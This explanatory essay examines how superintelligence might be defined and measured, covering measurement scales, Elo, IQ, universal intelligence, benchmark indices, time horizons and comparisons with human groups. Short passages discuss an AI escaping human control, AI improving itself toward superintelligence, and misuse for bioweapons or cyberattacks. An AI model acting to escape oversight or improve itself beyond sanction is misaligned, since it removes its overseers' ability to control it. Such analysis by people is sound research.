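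*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds no agreement on how to combine domains. It notes that a definition requiring expert performance at all tasks is still coherent when AI is much better at some tasks than others, but that partial progress becomes hard to interpret. An AI that beats people in 80 per cent of domains may be close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which domains make up the other 20 per cent.

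### Does intelligence have a single dimension?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, each with its own scale, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If there were a single scale, people should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence, but nobody has evidence for any such ranking. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but that does not place it above humans.

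This is a strong objection to ranking A above B by their mean. It does not work against the claim that B is superhuman, because an AI that is better than the best person in every domain is better on any scale that gives weight to those domains. Kelly has shown that many pairs of minds cannot be ranked, but he has not shown this for every pair. If two minds were equally likely to lead in each of ten independent domains, one would lead in all ten in only 1 of 512 comparisons. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real chance is probably higher, but there will often be no clear answer to which of two minds is smarter.

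Kelly doubts that anyone could build a single AI that surpasses people at everything. He argues that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a machine that does everything will be worse at each job than one designed for it. He compares AI with the machines of the industrial revolution, which as a class can outrun and outlift people, although no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

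However, a superintelligence has to beat only humans, not specialised machines. A general AI could be much weaker than Stockfish and still defeat every grandmaster, or it could run Stockfish itself. Yampolskiy (2020) argues more generally in *Human ≠ AGI* that one agent can contain many algorithms and choose among them, so it need not sacrifice one ability to gain another. Choosing among them is itself a skill, as Claude Code's trouble with the endgames suggests. Kelly's prediction that no single entity will do everything better than people has not yet failed, but trade-offs alone are a poor reason to expect it to hold.

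A developer might also achieve B's scores without building a general mind. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts AI researcher François Chollet's argument that benchmarks measure skill, which a developer can increase with enough training data. An AI could then lead in all five listed domains and do very badly in a sixth. This is why *Levels of AGI* includes learning new skills among its required tasks and recommends adding new tests over time.

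### Are humans general?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, thinks that definitions based on human tasks set the standard too low. He calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. He argues that humans fail this test because computers have learned to do things that no unaided person can, such as recover a password from the sound of typing or tell from a retinal image whether someone smokes.

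He borrows a thought experiment from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. If a surgeon rearranged an infant's fibres at random, the same information would still arrive, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The brain can learn to see only because it relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. In this view, human intelligence is specialised but looks general to people because they rarely think about the tasks it cannot do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, raises the same doubt and concludes that AGI is a flawed concept for describing the future of AI.

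Yampolskiy concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He reasons that an AI that could learn everything learnable could do whatever a superintelligence could, so there would be no stage between the two.

Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from his definition, but most people who use "AGI" mean something less demanding. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, defines generality by the tasks within human experience and accepts that this is general only in a limited sense. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" similarly excludes tasks few people care about, such as seeing with scrambled nerves. Being able to learn a skill is also different from having it. Yampolskiy limits his claim to skills that can be learned efficiently, but an AI that needed a year to learn each profession would be less capable in its first month than one that already knew them all.

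He also writes that if intelligence means average performance across all possible problems, modern AI was already smarter than any human in 2020, a result he calls somewhat controversial. This definition applies the mean rule again, but to so many domains that the ones people care about are a tiny fraction of them.

### Would a few strategic domains be enough?

For some purposes, breadth may be the wrong thing to measure. Yampolskiy writes that an AI can be dangerous without being general, and that superiority in "a few strategic domains" is enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence broadly, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but many of the dangers it describes each come from a single domain. These dangers include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, an AI virologist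 that helps terrorists make a bioweapon, and a system that reveals where nuclear submarines are hiding.

Sotos argues that people can supply the breadth that a savant lacks. If A's weak domains are persuasion and planning, a human partner who is the best in the world at both would raise its scores there from −1 to 0. The pair would then match or surpass the best human in every domain, leading by five points in three of them. He concludes that malicious people using savant software to design a microbe are a more urgent threat than a superintelligence doing the same.

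To show how little a superintelligence might add to existing risks, Sotos imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. Civilisation would have an even chance of surviving for 231 years. Adding one more biologist, or a superintelligence no more dangerous than one, would shorten this by 28 days. The result depends heavily on how dangerous the superintelligence is. Sotos also considers one with a 5 per cent chance per year of ending civilisation, which he treats as equivalent to 50,000 extra biologists. Adding it to the original 3,000 would reduce the 231 years to about 13. Sotos argues that 50,000 people able to end civilisation are a nearer and likelier prospect than murderous software.

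He adds that extremely capable savant software for biotechnology must exist before any superintelligence does, because a superintelligence has to excel in all domains. This does not quite follow, because the two could arrive together in a general model that becomes good at biology while improving at everything else. Also, under the definition he quotes, a superintelligence needs to excel only in "virtually all" domains, so biotechnology could be an exception.

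Breadth matters more when an AI works without human help. Morris and colleagues observe in the 2026 paper that planning a biological attack or a complicated cyberattack rarely depends on one skill, since it takes reasoning and programming as well as subject knowledge. A highly jagged AI might need people to fill its gaps, which would arguably make it less likely to escape human control than a smoother one. They also think a model whose weakest abilities are poor enough will have little effect on society whatever its strengths, because it needs at least some memory and planning ability to use them.

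Surpassing humans at AI research could matter more than surpassing them in most other domains, because the AI, or the people working with it, could then build a successor with the abilities it lacked if they had the computing power. Morris and colleagues warn that a spike in the skills needed for AI research could be a sign of AI improving itself. In *AI 2027*, AI gets from superhuman coding to superintelligence this way.

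## Can the size of an intelligence gap be measured?

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to "greatly" exceed humans, and the AI Futures Project's definition requires a lead of twice the gap between ordinary and outstanding people. To apply either definition, someone has to measure how far ahead of humans an AI is, and whether they can do so depends on the kind of scale they have.

An ordinal scale ranks things without showing how far apart they are, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, equal steps represent equal amounts. The increase from 1°C to 2°C is the same as from 2°C to 3°C, but 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the freezing point of water. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so one value can meaningfully be twice another. Length, time and temperature in kelvins are all measured on ratio scales.

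"Twice as intelligent" therefore needs a ratio scale, and "twice the gap" needs at least an interval scale. "Greatly exceeds" might need less. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, notes that people can often rank gaps they cannot measure. He considers Iceland more democratic than the United States and the United States more democratic than North Korea, and is confident the second gap is much larger. People might similarly agree that an AI's lead over the best chemist is larger than that chemist's lead over a student. Such agreement would lend some support to "greatly exceeds", but not to any particular multiple.

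Test scores usually rank ability without measuring the size of the gaps. A runner who takes 20 seconds over 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, but someone who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone who gets 4. Sometimes even the ranking is doubtful. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* compares two Google models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. One solved about 40 per cent of the ordinary problems and 20 per cent of the hardest ones, while the other solved about 60 per cent and 5 per cent. Which model is better at mathematics depends on how much weight the hardest problems are given.

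### IQ beyond the human range

An IQ score describes a person's position in a human population. The makers of a classical IQ test rank the test-takers, use the bell curve to convert each rank into standard deviations above or below the average, and set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15. An IQ of 150 means that about one person in 2,300 scores at least that high, not that the person is 50 per cent more intelligent than average. As Lewis notes, this method makes the step from 85 to 100 the same size as the step from 130 to 145, whatever the real differences in ability.

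An IQ score describes a person's rank in a population, so a score far above the human range doesn't refer to anything. On the bell curve, an IQ of 195 corresponds to one person in about 8 billion, roughly the world's population, and 200 to one in 76 billion. Two AIs that outscored every human would both rank above all humans, even if one were much better than the other. Giving one an IQ of 250 and the other 400 would require extending the curve beyond any real population, as the AI Futures Project does with its imaginary parallel Earths.

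### The same scores on different scales

Suppose the median professional solves 50 per cent of a set of problems, the best human 90 per cent and an AI 99 per cent. The best human leads the median professional by 40 percentage points and the AI leads the best human by 9, so the AI's lead is about 0.23 times the size of the best human's.

Another way to compare them is by their odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds are 1 for the median professional, 9 for the best human and 99 for the AI. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log-odds, are 0, 2.20 and 4.60. On this scale, the AI leads the best human by 2.40 and the best human leads the median professional by 2.20, so the AI's lead is 1.09 times as large.

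Two more scales are just as easy to defend. One converts each success rate into standard deviations, on the assumption that ability follows a bell curve. The other uses the ratio of error rates. The best human makes a fifth as many mistakes as the median professional, and the AI makes a tenth as many as the best human.

| Scale | AI's lead, as a multiple of the best human's lead | Score needed for a lead of twice the human gap |
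|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.23 | 170% (impossible) |
| Standard deviations | 0.82 | 99.994% |
| Log-odds | 1.09 | 99.86% |
| Factor by which mistakes fall | 1.43 | 99.6% |

A definition that uses a multiple of the human range therefore means little without a specified scale. In 10,000 problems, "twice the gap" allows 40 mistakes on the last scale, about 14 on a log-odds scale, and fewer than one on a standard-deviation scale.

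One reason to prefer log-odds to percentage points is that they can keep the AI's relative lead the same when a test gets easier. Suppose an easier set of problems multiplied everyone's odds by nine. The scores would become 90, 98.8 and 99.9 per cent. Although nobody's ability had changed, the AI's relative lead would fall from 0.23 to 0.13 in percentage points, but stay at 1.09 in log-odds. However, this works only if the easier problems help everyone by the same factor, and real tests differ in how sharply they separate strong candidates from weak ones.

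### Elo ratings

Chess has something closer to a real unit of ability, because being good at chess is nearly the same thing as being likely to win. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the Elo formula is:

Expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The expected score is A's average share of the points, with a draw counting as half. A rating lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, and a lead of 120 to odds of two to one. The ratings form only an interval scale, so the ratio of two ratings doesn't measure relative strength. A player rated 1441 has half of Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, but the formula gives Carlsen odds of about 4,000 to one. Lewis explains that converting ratings into odds produces a ratio scale, where zero means losing to everyone and twice the strength means twice the odds against any opponent.

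Stockfish's rating of about 3700 is 818 rating points above Carlsen's peak, so its expected score is 0.991 per game against him, or about 111 points for every one of his. Carlsen could earn that one point from two draws, without winning a game.

This calculation treats the two ratings as if they were on one scale, but engines mostly play engines and people mostly play people. Because the formula uses only rating differences, adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines, but it would raise the predicted odds against Carlsen from 111 to about 350. Subtracting 200 points would lower them to 35. Only games between people and engines can show how the two scales line up, and very one-sided matches provide little information about that.

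Even exact odds would leave some doubt about how much better Stockfish is. Lewis believes the best engines would never lose to a person, however many games they played, but he is reluctant to call them infinitely better at chess. He thinks they win partly by finding superhuman moves, but more because people eventually make a clear mistake and engines do not.

Outside games, the odds that one system beats another don't measure how much better its work is. If one model beats another at a coding contest 99.9 per cent of the time, its odds are about 1,000 to one, but it might write only slightly better programs.

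### Ceilings

The rules of a game can limit how far one player can outperform another. A careful child can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a perfect machine would score 50 per cent against the child and should have the same Elo rating.

Chess engines may be approaching a ceiling of this kind. Lewis reports that the best ones draw with each other so reliably that tournaments start them from positions that favour one side. If a perfect player won one game in ten against such an engine and drew the rest, it would score 55 per cent, and its rating would be only 35 points higher. The perfect player might still do much better than the engine from a bad position.

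A test's maximum score can also fall short of the limit of the ability it measures. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, expect OpenAI's models o1 and o3 to do almost perfectly on WinoGrande, an easy language test, although o3 is more capable. At the other extreme, the first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, even though the second is much better. A tie at 100 per cent might mean that two systems have reached the limit of the domain, or only that the questions were too easy.

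### Beating humans and nearing the limit

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* sets out a scale that needs no unit. Arbital was a reference website where Yudkowsky published much of his work on AI alignment.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Cannot do anything that its human operators cannot | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
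| Infrahuman | Weaker overall, but capable of surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | Home-computer chess in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess programs around 2016 |
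| Strongly superhuman | Far better, or wins in ways that people do not understand | Computer arithmetic; the first signs in go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Perfect | Checkers programs in 2007 |

"Superhuman" is stricter here than in ordinary use, because the AI must win every time. Yudkowsky elsewhere uses "weakly superhuman" for a machine that beats all humans most of the time and most humans all of the time.

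The lower levels describe how a machine performs against people. "Efficient" means that people have nothing to add to the machine's performance. The evidence for this in chess is that teams of a person and a program began losing to programs alone, though Arbital says so tentatively and asks readers for a citation. "Optimal" means that the machine performs as well as possible, regardless of what people can do.

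A system does not have to reach these levels in order. A person can play tic-tac-toe optimally, so an optimal machine is not superhuman at that game. Stockfish is strongly superhuman at chess but not fully efficient, because a person can still correct its evaluation of some blocked positions.

Efficiency is useful because people can test for it by adding human advice and checking whether the results improve. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an AI that is efficient relative to all of humanity in every domain is almost surely superintelligent. The page compares efficiency to the short-term prices of heavily traded assets, which may be wrong, but not in a direction an ordinary investor can predict. The test does not measure the size of the AI's lead, since human advice could fail to help both a slightly better AI and a vastly better one.

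The size of the gap between an AI and humans doesn't show how close the AI is to the limit of possible skill, and people are poor judges of that. Go players measure differences in strength in handicap stones, the extra stones a weaker player places at the start. Arbital quotes a remark that go masters had thought they were one or two stones below God, but after playing AlphaGo thought it was more like three or four. They had underestimated how much better Go could be played because they had never met a much stronger player.

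### A universal measure of intelligence

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, tried to define intelligence without reference to humans. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes actions in response to what it observes. Their formula is:

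Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which sends the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
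- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a million times as much as one that takes 30. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. When an intelligence test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A more complicated formula also fits the sequence and gives 58, but choosing it would seem unintelligent.

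The score is a weighted average over a vast number of tasks. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is one complex environment among many. A simple program scores higher if it records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats them, since it can do slightly better than chance in almost every environment.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. It discards those that conflict with its observations, works out the possible futures under the rest, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Its score is a weighted average across environments, and other agents can do better in some of them. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger hands over a $10 note each time a player says "yes", but shoots the player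 for saying it in the thirteenth round. An intelligent agent would keep saying "yes", while a dim one might say "no" by luck and survive.

In principle, this measure provides the ratio scale that IQ lacks, because zero means no reward in any environment. But no agent can score higher than AIXI, which limits how large a lead over humans can be. If humans scored half as much as AIXI, nothing could be more than twice as intelligent as they are, and if they scored a thousandth as much, a thousandfold lead would be possible. Legg and Hutter did not know how humans would score. People should do well in extremely simple environments. In others, they might do no better than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

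Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable. To prove that a description of an environment is the shortest, a program would have to rule out every shorter one, and no general method can determine which of those will eventually produce an output and which will run forever. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test difficult to build. Testers can only estimate an agent's score from a finite sample of environments.

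The score also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer on which the descriptions run. Changing the machine lengthens any description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for reasonable machines. But a difference of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of a million, and Deep Blue would score much better on a machine designed with the rules of chess built in. This is a serious problem when comparing two real systems, because the choice of machine might decide which one scores higher.

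Some people also reject the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decision-making in many environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. Without it, Legg and Hutter would need another reason to give simple environments so much weight, and different weights could change the ranking.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure to give their informal definitions some formal grounding. They do not apply it literally or calculate a score for any system. They argue that intelligence lies on a continuum with AIXI at the end, so they can describe AGI and ASI roughly as long as the two differ significantly in score. They concede that critics may consider average performance over all computable worlds irrelevant to AI in the real world. Restricting the average to tasks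 of human interest would make it more relevant but could invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI.

This is a good reason to think that machine intelligence need not stop at the human level, but it does not show how far beyond that level it could go. The score rises smoothly with computing power only for ideal algorithms, and Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to be jagged. They also note that brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

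### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In practice, researchers use scales built from existing tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one number. This lets researchers compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

Ho and colleagues developed the method using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that:

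Score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. The method resembles Elo, with benchmarks in place of opponents. If α_b is 1, a model that scores 88 per cent is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27 per cent is 1 unit below it, so the two models are 3 units apart.

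The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so ratios between scores are meaningless. On the paper's scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 or 1.97, depending on the version, so GPT-5's score is about 1.4 times as high. For the published index, the ECI, Epoch AI rescaled the numbers to put the two models at 150 and 130, and the ratio fell to 1.15. Epoch AI says that absolute ECI values are meaningless on their own.

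Epoch AI claims that the intervals between scores are meaningful, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this, arguing that the intervals come from the assumed S-shaped curve and that other curves can fit the data as well. If each benchmark could have a differently shaped curve, the scores would show only a ranking.

This matters for a claim that AI progress sped up in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Lewis notes that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about 1.5 times as sharply on average as older ones, and that many of them test kinds of reasoning that newer models are good at. He thinks these changes in the tests might explain the apparent acceleration, though he says his evidence is far from conclusive.

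The index is even less informative about leads over humans. Ho and colleagues fitted it to AI models alone, so it has no human level. People could take the same benchmarks, but a person might match a strong model on one and a weak model on another. Lewis expects a scale built from AI results to work much less well for people, because people's strengths and weaknesses follow a different pattern. The top of the scale is also a problem, because a benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when few models do well on it. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks.

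A higher ECI score is therefore reasonable evidence that one AI is generally better than another, but ECI scores cannot show that an AI is twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median human.

### Task length in human time

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time. Time has a true zero, so one horizon can be twice as long as another. But an AI with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as capable.

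Ho and colleagues found that adding a fixed amount to a model's capability score multiplies its time horizon by a fixed factor. GPT-5 scores 1.05 units above GPT-4, which by their formula corresponds to a time horizon about 48 times as long. Steady growth in the score is therefore exponential growth in the time horizon, and the data do not determine which measure shows the true size of the gap.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Lewis notes that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, this step would be a greater advance than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. He thinks the horizon rose so much because the time a person needs for a task rises exponentially as the task becomes harder for them, so a moderate difference in ability can produce a very large difference in time.

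The length of a task also depends on who does it. METR found that its own engineers completed tasks from their own work about ten times as fast as the outside testers it had hired. An AI that could barely complete those tasks would have a horizon about ten times as long if METR used the testers' times instead of the engineers'.

A model can have a long time horizon without having a large lead over people. Lewis puts the testers' own time horizon at about an hour and a half, because they often failed the longer tasks. Opus 4.6's horizon was about eight times as long, but that does not make it eight times as good as a software engineer, because the tasks were tidier than much ordinary work.

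Time horizons fail as a measure for tasks that no human can finish. Lewis asks how long an average physicist in 1915 would have needed to discover general relativity. If that physicist would never have discovered it, the task has no length, and an AI that could do it would not get a longer time horizon. A time horizon can show that an AI does longer tasks than its predecessor, but it becomes less useful as AI moves beyond what people can do.

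### From a score to a practical advantage

Even a perfect scale would not show how much difference a gap makes in practice. In the earlier example, the best human solves 90 per cent of problems and the AI solves 99 per cent. If a job consists of 20 such problems and a single mistake ruins it, the human finishes 12 per cent of jobs and the AI 82 per cent, so a lead of 9 percentage points on problems becomes a lead of 70 on jobs.

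Suppose that checking an answer is easy and that the human and the AI each get three independent attempts. The human then solves 99.9 per cent of the problems and the AI 99.9999 per cent. Their gap in log-odds has nearly tripled, from 2.4 to 6.9, but in practice the AI solves only about one more problem in every thousand.

Competition can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in results. A player who wins 60 per cent of games will win a match of 101 games about 98 per cent of the time. Lewis observes that the footballer Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster or kick ten times harder than an ordinary professional, although the best players' earnings and championships can exceed others' by orders of magnitude. A moderately superhuman AI might similarly win most contracts, or most conflicts, against people who were nearly as capable.

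A large lead in intelligence can also make little difference when something else is the obstacle. Genewein and colleagues note, for example, that imprecise measurements limit what any system can predict. An AI far more intelligent than any meteorologist might forecast next month's weather only slightly better.

Software engineering provides some evidence from real work. AI time horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026. Lewis reports that over that period METR first found that AI made engineers about 20 per cent less productive, and later that it made them about 20 per cent more productive, though Lewis attaches many caveats to the later figure. Time horizons thus grew about fivefold while productivity with AI grew about one and a half times.

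## Which humans must the AI surpass?

The size of an AI's lead also depends on which humans it has to beat. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition in which about forty talented mathematics students and specialists formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems and could use the internet but not generative AI. OpenAI's o4-mini attempted the same problems and solved 22 per cent, which was more than the average team (19 per cent) but less than the best teams (about 26 per cent) and much less than the 35 per cent that at least one team solved.

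None of these human scores is clearly the right one. The combined score counts a problem as solved if any team solved it, so the humans had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. But no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects, so the average score probably understates what a well-chosen team could do. Epoch AI thought a fair human score for the competition was between 20 and 30 per cent. Newer models are much stronger, but anyone who calls them superhuman still has to specify which humans they surpass.

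### Four standards

An AI can surpass the median person and the best individual in each field but still fall short of a large organisation or humanity as a whole. Suppose an AI is 20 per cent more productive than the best expert in every field, and only one copy of it is running. If designing a smartphone takes 1,000 expert-years of work, a company with 1,000 experts might finish in a year, while the AI would need 833 years.

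Large organisations do best at work that people can divide among themselves. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* points out that no number of people could write an operating system in one minute. It adds that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, although Einstein succeeded. The AI in the example might therefore beat the company at a problem like Einstein's and lose to it at designing a phone.

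Real organisations also make mistakes that outsiders can see. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* notes that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses a chief executive or abandons a policy that investors had long thought wrong. An AI that outperformed a typical large company might still do worse than a well-run one.

Humanity as a whole is a higher standard than any one organisation. Suppose an AI could do the work of any research field ten times as fast as the field itself, but only one field at a time. If humanity had 300 such fields, the AI could keep up with only ten of them. The two standards are much closer for tasks where extra people add little, such as choosing a chess move.

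Humanity's total intelligence may also be the wrong benchmark, since people might manage to use only a fraction of it. One participant in the debate over "overwhelming superintelligence" suggested comparing all machine intelligence with the human intelligence that people can coordinate. If one person in a thousand joined a coordinated effort, the AI would be compared with 8 million people rather than 8 billion, though the fraction would probably rise in an emergency.

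### DeepMind's standard

The Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* gives an unusually detailed version of the organisation standard. Genewein and colleagues ask readers to imagine a group of people working on a single problem under these conditions:

- The group has tens of thousands of members, roughly as many as a whole specialised research field or a large corporation.
- Its members are experts and coordinate well.
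- They have ten years.
- They have only the technology, textbooks and other cultural products of 2010.

An ASI must reliably outperform such groups on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The figures are illustrative, and the paper's summary refers only to "thousands" of experts. The group's members can come from the entire human population. Its result is the best that any number of them could achieve, even if that is one person working alone, so adding ten thousand average physicists to Einstein cannot lower the standard.

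The date is fixed because better tools and education let people do more, so the standard of human performance changes over time. In the extreme case, people could match any ASI by building one and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that their comparison group could not build an ASI in ten years with the technology of 2010, which predates the current boom in neural networks.

Fixing the date means an AI might qualify as an ASI even though people with modern tools could still keep up with it. For example, if AI tools made a present-day company twice as productive as its 2010 equivalent, an AI could beat the 2010 company and lose to the present-day one. A judge would also have to estimate how well the 2010 group would have done, since nobody can assemble it today.

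The tenfold speed requirement is also too strict for work that involves waiting, such as long studies of patients. The phrase "virtually all tasks" must exclude such work, since the paper acknowledges limits on how much AI can speed up physical work.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they called "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with the help of a large group of people. This resembles Arbital's "efficient" level and doesn't require choosing a date or a number of people. They rejected it partly because it might set a much higher bar, since people who use AI themselves might go on improving an ASI's results for a long time. They also thought it could be misunderstood, because even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, they would still have to use the ASI to produce things they found worthwhile.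 This second reason is more an objection to the name "obsolescence" than to the test.

Some writers place an expert-level system between AGI and ASI. As they define it, the system has a wider range of abilities than any person, but specialists can still equal or beat it in their own fields.

### Would 300,000 copies be a superintelligence?

If the group has 30,000 experts, ten years of their work amounts to 300,000 person-years. An AI company could do the same amount of work in one year by running 300,000 copies of an expert-level AI at human speed. If people work about 2,000 hours a year and the copies run nonstop, about 68,000 copies would be enough.

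Genewein and colleagues would probably accept a large enough collection of this kind as an ASI. They write that running more copies does not make any single copy more intelligent, but they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster, would amount to an ASI. The 300,000 copies are a much weaker case because they would only equal the human group, which an ASI has to outperform reliably. The copies must also be experts, because the paper's AGI is only as capable as the median person, and 300,000 median people might never solve a problem that needs an Einstein.

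The number of copies could grow quickly. The paper estimates that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If that continued and all the growth went into running copies, a company with 300 expert-level copies could run 300,000 three years later. The company would have grown from the equivalent of a small institute to that of a research field, even if no copy became more capable. However, more capable models may need more computing power per copy, and the trend may not last.

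Counting person-years also leaves out the order in which work must be done. Suppose one of the ten years consists of steps that must follow one another. Ten times as many workers could do the other nine years' work in 0.9 years, but the sequential steps would still take a year, for a total of 1.9 years. No number of extra copies could bring the total below one year. If the 300,000 copies also worked twice as fast as people, they would finish in 0.95 years and meet the tenfold target.

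The copies also have to coordinate. *Superminds Test* (2026) defines collective intelligence as a group doing better than its best member could alone. It notes that agents that never read each other's work are equivalent to independent agents, however capable each one is. Without communication, 300,000 copies would make 300,000 separate attempts at the same problem.

In studies of people, groups often do better than individuals, but adding members does not always help. AI Impacts describes a 1952 experiment in which groups beat individuals at games like twenty questions, though groups of four did no better than pairs. In a 2010 study, a group's performance depended more on how well its members coordinated than on their average or highest intelligence. These groups were small, so the results are weak evidence about organisations of 30,000 people and even weaker evidence about 300,000 copies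 of an AI.

AI systems might coordinate better than people because they can exchange information much faster. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could talk to every employee directly, which would reduce the need for layers of management. But a group of 300,000 has about 45 billion possible pairs of members, a hundred times as many as a group of 30,000. The researchers expect larger groups to need more organising but do not know how quickly the effort would grow.

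Copies of one model may also lack the variety that helps human groups. When many people estimate something, their random errors tend to cancel out, and averaging 100 independent estimates cuts the typical error to a tenth. Copies with the same training would probably share many of their mistakes. If half the variance in their errors were shared, averaging any number of copies would reduce the typical error by less than 30 per cent. Giving the copies different instructions or information might make them more varied, but how much a group of near-identical AIs gains from working together is an open question.

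If poor coordination wasted half of the copies' effort, matching the human group would take 600,000 copies instead of 300,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI, because the definition assumes that the humans coordinate well, while real copies might not.

### One copy, all copies or a system with tools

People debating "overwhelming superintelligence" have asked whether to count one copy of an AI or all of its copies. People also have to decide whether to count the AI's tools.

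If all the copies count, the label depends on the owner's computing power. The same model might be an ASI at a company that could run a million copies but not at one that could run a thousand. "ASI" would describe how a company uses a model rather than the model itself. Counting all the copies seems reasonable if they work together closely, but less so if they serve a million unconnected customers, since nobody is directing them at one problem.

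Tools raise a similar difficulty. A general AI that can run Stockfish is superhuman at chess, but so is a person who can run it. If the AI has today's software and the humans have only software from 2010, some of the AI's lead comes from the software.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) tries to make the comparison fairer by giving the AI and groups of human experts the same tests, infrastructure and price limits. The price limits also restrict how many copies of itself the AI can use. To reach the top level, superintelligence, the AI must outperform the experts by a statistically significant margin in every family of tasks and improve itself at an accelerating rate.

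A statistically significant margin shows that the AI is ahead of the group, but not that it is far ahead. The test divides the AI's average lead by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty that shrinks as the number of tasks grows, and the suggested minimum result is 2. If the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average lead of 2 points is enough on 100 tasks, and 0.2 points is enough on 10,000.

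### Is it the intelligence or the equipment?

One critic of the word "superintelligence" argues that "super" describes a machine's equipment, not its intelligence. In the critic's view, the advantages people usually mention, such as speed, memory, copying and instant sharing of knowledge, let a machine do the same things people do, only faster and on a larger scale, much as a crane lifts heavier loads than a person can.

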